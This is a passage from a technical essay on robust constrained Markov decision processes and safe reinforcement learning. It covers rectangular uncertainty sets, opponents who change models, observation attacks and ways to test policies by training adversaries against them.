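Ganguly and colleagues' example of a car merging into a busy lane fits a rectangular set well. Suppose an assertive merge leads to a near miss 1% of the time if the driver behind yields and 8% if the driver blocks. For a gentle merge, the rate is 1% if the driver yields and 3% if the driver speeds up. An (s, a)-rectangular set gives each maneuver its own range, so a worst-case planner assumes 8% for an assertive merge and 3% for a gentle one. If the overall near-miss rate must stay within 5%, the car may merge assertively at most 40% of the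 time. The plan accounts for the worse response that an assertive merge provokes, even though the designer has no model of how drivers decide.

A driver might also respond differently each time, or remember earlier encounters. In *Robust dynamic programming* (technical report 2002, article 2005), Iyengar compared a static opponent, who must use the same probabilities at every visit to a state and action, with a dynamic one, who can change them each time. He proved that both can do equal damage to an agent with a stationary policy. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) credits the (s, a)-rectangular model to Iyengar and to Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005).

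Grand-Clément gives a short proof. Once the agent has settled on a policy π, the opponent has an ordinary MDP to solve:

- The states are the pairs (s, a).
- The actions available at (s, a) are the distributions that the set contains for that pair.
- The next pair is (s′, a′) with probability P(s, a, s′) π(a′|s′).

The opponent wants to minimize the agent's total reward. In an MDP like this, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. The opponent can therefore do just as well by choosing one distribution for each state-action pair and never changing it, which is the same as picking a single model from the uncertainty set.

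A failed attempt always leaves the machine with less future service than a successful one, so a success probability of 0.25 does the most harm at every attempt, whatever happened before. A crew that varied its success probability based on earlier visits could therefore do no more harm than one that kept it at 0.25.

The proof applies to each total separately, so it covers constraints as well as reward. A robust CMDP guards against more than any one opponent can do, because no crew can produce the worst models for reward and for service at once.

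The adversary that Ganguly and colleagues study also chooses from a fixed set. For a given state and agent action, each adversary action leads to one distribution over next states. These distributions form an (s, a)-rectangular set, each paired with a reward and a utility. A policy that is safe for every model in this set is safe against every adversary allowed in their setting. The advantage of RHC-UCRL is that it learns these distributions from experience.

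### When the order of moves matters

How much damage an opponent can do may depend on what the opponent sees before choosing. Grand-Clément considers opponents who choose the transition probabilities

- after seeing the current state and the agent's action
- after seeing the state but before the agent acts
- before seeing the state.

If the set is (s, a)-rectangular, all of them have the same options. If it is only s-rectangular, seeing the action can help.

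Suppose a rival can delay one of two service contractors but not both. The delayed contractor succeeds with probability 0.25 and the other with probability 0.75. If the rival has to decide before the operator picks a contractor at random, attempts succeed half the time, and an attempt rate of 4/17 is enough. If the rival can wait until the operator has called a contractor, it can delay that one, so attempts succeed only a quarter of the time and the operator needs a rate of 8/17.

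In general, an opponent who sees the state and action can do as much damage as the smallest (s, a)-rectangular set containing the original one permits, so the designer has to plan with that larger set. The earlier objection to rectangular sets therefore doesn't always hold. When one crew serviced both new and worn machines, the rectangular set included a case in which the crew did well on new machines and badly on worn ones. That case is unrealistic if success depends only on the crew's skill, but it can happen if the crew decides at each visit how hard to work, and then the designer should keep it.

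Without rectangularity, even an opponent who never sees the current state may gain by switching models. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent moves between two states and earns 1 whenever it stays in place. One model always sends the agent to the first state, another always sends it to the second, and the set also contains their mixtures. With a discount factor of 0.5, no fixed mixture brings the agent's total reward below 0.875. An opponent who alternates between the two models makes the agent move at every step and brings the total to zero, so checking every fixed model in the set would not reveal the worst case.

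*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) extends the equality between fixed and changing models from s-rectangular sets to any compact convex set that satisfies a weaker condition.

The equality also requires the agent to follow a stationary policy. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) quotes Iyengar's warning that a stationary policy is not the agent's best choice against a static opponent. An agent with memory can work out which model it faces, but acting on that conclusion can hurt the agent if the opponent can change the model.

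Grand-Clément analyzes a guessing game of this kind. At every other step the agent picks one of two actions, and the opponent decides which one gives a reward of 1 at the next step. If the opponent must keep the same choice, the agent can guess once and then repeat the winning action. With a discount factor of 0.5, the average discounted reward of this strategy is 0.417. If the opponent can switch, an agent using the same strategy wins the first round half the time and loses every later round, for an average of 0.25. Picking at random every time gives an average of 0.333 against either opponent.

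### Responses that are missing from the data

The equivalence covers only models inside the set, and a set estimated from past data may leave out responses that the old policy never provoked. Suppose the machine's crew succeeds half the time when requests are infrequent. Once the attempt rate x exceeds 0.4, the crew starts skipping visits and the success probability falls to 0.2. The operator collected the log at a low attempt rate, so the range from 0.25 to 0.75 doesn't include this lower probability.

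The robust plan, x = 8/17 or about 0.47, violates the limit because its extra caution takes it across the threshold. It delivers service of 8/89, or 0.090, below the required 0.111. The nominal plan, x = 4/17, would have met the limit because it never provokes the crew.

Ganguly and colleagues are right about a set like this one, but the problem is the set, not worst-case planning. A set that reached down to 0.2 would have given x = 10/17, which is safe. More generally, let U contain every model that the opponent could produce in response to any policy. A policy's worst-case utility over U can't be higher than its utility under the opponent's actual response, so a policy that meets the limit throughout U also meets it against the opponent.

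This also settles the earlier example of a crew that never visits on more than 7% of working steps. At an attempt rate of x, the crew's success probability is at most 0.07/x, which falls to 0.07 if the operator attempts service at every working step. No plan is safe for a set that includes probabilities this low, which is the correct result because this crew cannot deliver enough service at any attempt rate. With the wider set, the operator would have known to hire a second crew before running the machine.

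Finding the responses that belong in U is difficult. The confidence intervals described earlier don't help, because they are valid only if attempts keep succeeding at the same rate under the new policy. The designer has to know something about the people involved, or try other policies and watch how they react.

### Attacks on what the agent observes

An opponent can also alter the agent's observations rather than the environment. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, were among the first to study this for constrained agents. Their attacker replaces each observed state with another within a fixed distance. The true state, transition probabilities and costs stay the same.

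Liu and colleagues' most surprising attacker tries to raise the agent's reward. The best safe policy, by definition, earns the most reward possible within the safety limit, so an attacker who pushes reward above that level must cause a violation. An operator who watches only the reward sees an improvement. Liu and colleagues also trained policies against their attackers and report that these policies stayed within their limits better under attack in simulated control tasks.

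The increase in cost that an attack can cause can be bounded in terms of how sharply the policy's action probabilities change with the observation, but this bound is very loose for long tasks. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99, each step costs at most 1, and the attacker can change the action probabilities by at most 0.01 in total variation. The bound then allows the discounted cost to increase by about 980, although no policy can have a discounted cost above 100.

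A wider set of transition models is the wrong defense here, as the machine example shows. Suppose an attacker makes the sensor always read "in service", and the controller attempts service only when the sensor reads "working". The controller then makes no attempts, so service falls to zero and reward rises to its maximum of 2. The attack has the same effect on this controller as u = 0, but no plan is safe for a set that includes u = 0.

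If attempting service does no harm when the machine is already in service, the controller can attempt it at the same rate whatever the sensor shows, so that the false reading has no effect. A planner that models only the transitions cannot find this solution, because its policies depend on the true state.

More recent work also addresses observation attacks, but not always their effect on safety. The 2026 training method by Andam and colleagues, described earlier, limits how much return a policy may lose under attack but does not limit the cost it may incur.

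### Costs and limits that an opponent controls

If an opponent controls the costs, the order of moves matters again. In the earlier example, with six visits to one state-action pair and four to another, the worst total cost was 2.8 when the set of cost tables was an ellipsoid and 3.2 when it was a box.

An opponent who can reset the costs at every visit gets around this by raising whichever cost the agent is about to incur. Every cost table the opponent uses lies inside the ellipsoid, but the total cost reaches 3.2, which exceeds the limit of 3. The box is rectangular, so it already covers this opponent. A chance constraint offers even less protection, because an opponent can choose one of the unlikely bad tables every time.

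A change in the limit itself is easier to handle, because the strictest possible limit is the worst one for every policy. If someone might raise the machine's service requirement from 1/9 to 1/8, the robust plan's attempt rate only has to rise from 8/17 to 8/15.

When costs change between episodes, a learner can't always match the best policy in hindsight, but a robust plan still stays within the limit if its uncertainty set contains every cost table the opponent uses.

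### Opponents who wait or probe

*A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (Kreidl, 2025) models a computer system that is normal, under attack or failed. The defender can wait, defend or reset the system. An attack is equally likely to start at every step when the system is normal, and Kreidl concedes that this treats attackers as "naive and static". A strategic attacker might suppress or delay activity when monitoring is most intense. The manuscript is essentially unreviewed, and this point comes from a discussion of possible extensions rather than his analysis.

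If the uncertainty set is rectangular and contains everything an opponent can do, waiting to change behavior doesn't help the opponent against a frozen stationary policy, because Iyengar's result covers changes at any time. Probing the policy doesn't help either, because the worst-case calculation already assumes that the opponent knows it.

An adversary does gain by waiting if the designer learns from its behavior. For example, suppose in Kreidl's formulas that each step under attack carries a penalty of 1, a reset carries a penalty of 10, and resets always work. Resetting as soon as an attack begins then gives a lower penalty than waiting for the attack to succeed only if attacks start on fewer than one normal step in nine. An attacker who controls how often attacks start can therefore influence which policy the defender chooses, then behave differently once the defender has committed.

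Methods that become less cautious as data accumulate, such as pessimistic planning from a log or FlexDOME's shrinking margin, have the same weakness. A crew that works well only while the operator is keeping the log does the same harm as wear that begins after the log ends. In both cases, the designer needs an allowance that doesn't shrink with more data.

### Sets that are too wide

A designer who fears missing a response can keep widening the set, but eventually no policy will satisfy the limit. In the earlier example, the crew skips visits when the attempt rate exceeds 0.4. The table assumes that the success probability is reliably 0.5 below that threshold and shows what happens as the response above it gets worse. Each widened set runs from the value in the first column up to 0.75.

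| Success probability once x exceeds 0.4 | Service from the original robust plan, x = 8/17 | Attempt rate for the widened set | Reward guaranteed over the widened set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.090 | 0.59 | 1.639 |
| 0.15 | 0.068 | 0.78 | 1.545 |
| 0.10 | 0.046 | none | none |

In every row, the nominal plan x = 4/17 is safe and earns 1.889. The robust planner rejects it because a fixed set applies the crew's worst response to every policy, including policies that would never provoke that response. This is the strongest case for Ganguly and colleagues' objection. A fixed set can always be made wide enough to be safe, but it may then rule out every policy even though a safe one exists. A set that changed with the policy would avoid this problem, but the designer would have to know roughly where the threshold was.

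Real opponents also have particular goals. A rival who wanted to reduce the operator's earnings would make service attempts succeed as often as possible, so the machine would get far more service than it needs. An operator who was sure of the rival's aim could attempt service much less often, but that plan would fail if the rival actually wanted the machine to break down.

Limits on what an opponent can do are often easier to justify than assumptions about its goals. *Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026) examines the effect of such a limit in a model of a five-host computer network. The attacker can spread from a compromised host to a connected one, or destroy a host that is already compromised. The defender can monitor, isolate, reconnect or repair hosts. At least three hosts must stay running, and the database and its backup must never both be compromised or destroyed. The model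 is deterministic and these rules allow no exceptions, so the problem is simpler than a CMDP with a limit on an average.

In the main version, the attacker may use the destroy action only twice. A rectangular set over the original states can't represent this budget, because the attacker's options depend on its earlier actions. Hsain and Almuhammadi solve this by adding a count of past destroy actions to the state, which makes the state space four times larger.

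They find the positions that the defender can hold by working backwards from the unsafe ones:

1. Mark every unsafe position as lost.
2. Mark an attacker's position as lost if at least one available move leads to a lost position.
3. Mark a defender's position as lost if every available move leads to a lost position.
4. Repeat the last two steps until nothing changes.

Removing some of the attacker's moves can never add a position that is lost for the defender, because a position where the attacker moves becomes lost only through an available move. Of the 50,000 positions that were not already unsafe, the defender could hold 23,730 with the budget and 20,526 without it. On average, 72% of the defender's actions were safe with the budget, compared with 46% without it.

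The defender could keep the network safe from the starting position in both versions, but planning for an unlimited attacker left the defender less freedom to pursue other aims.

Even a safe defense can perform badly. Hsain and Almuhammadi compared two networks, one with many extra connections and one without a shortcut that bypassed the web server. The number of positions the defender could hold differed by only about 2%. They then trained an attacker and a defender against each other, with the defender restricted to safe actions. On average, 22.7% of hosts were free of intrusion or disruption in the first network and 80.7% in the second. The two designs would have looked almost equal in a worst-case analysis of the safety rules alone.

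### Training an opponent against the finished policy

To test whether a fixed set is wide enough, researchers should freeze the finished policy and train a new opponent against it. The evaluation of RHC-UCRL used an adversary from its own training, and Hsain and Almuhammadi trained the policy and adversary together. Liu and colleagues come closer to this test because their attackers search for the most damaging observations for a given policy, but these attackers do not alter the transitions.

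Training such an opponent is no harder in principle than training an ordinary agent, because the frozen policy is part of the opponent's environment. The opponent should aim to reduce the constrained utility, because one trained to reduce reward would push the machine's success probability up to 0.75 and make the policy look very safe.

Testing requires two versions of the opponent, because the planning algorithm and the uncertainty set can each fail. An opponent confined to the set tests the algorithm. If it pushes utility below the guaranteed value, the algorithm or its value estimates are wrong. An opponent with all the means a real one would have, including control over sensor readings, costs and timing where relevant, tests the set. Against the machine's robust plan, the confined opponent should be able to reduce service to 0.111. A crew that could lower its success probability to 0.2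 would reduce service to 0.090, showing that the set was too narrow.

Comparing methods also requires training a separate opponent against each policy, because an opponent trained against one policy may miss the weaknesses of another. The baselines should include an ordinary constrained policy with a stricter limit, as in the matched test in the previous section.

A poorly trained attacker can make an unsafe policy look safe. In Hsain and Almuhammadi's experiments, the attacker with unlimited destroy actions at first reduced the share of clean hosts less than the one with a budget. It used a third of its random exploratory moves on destroy actions, which cannot reduce that share. It became more damaging than the budgeted attacker only after about 1,770 of the 3,000 training episodes. Stopping the test at episode 1,000 would have led to the conclusion that removing the budget made the attacker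 weaker.

The opponent therefore needs long training from several random starts, and researchers should report the most damaging result, not the average. In problems small enough to solve exactly, they can also check the opponent first by confining it to a rectangular set, where a well-trained opponent should reduce utility to the value given by the robust Bellman equation.
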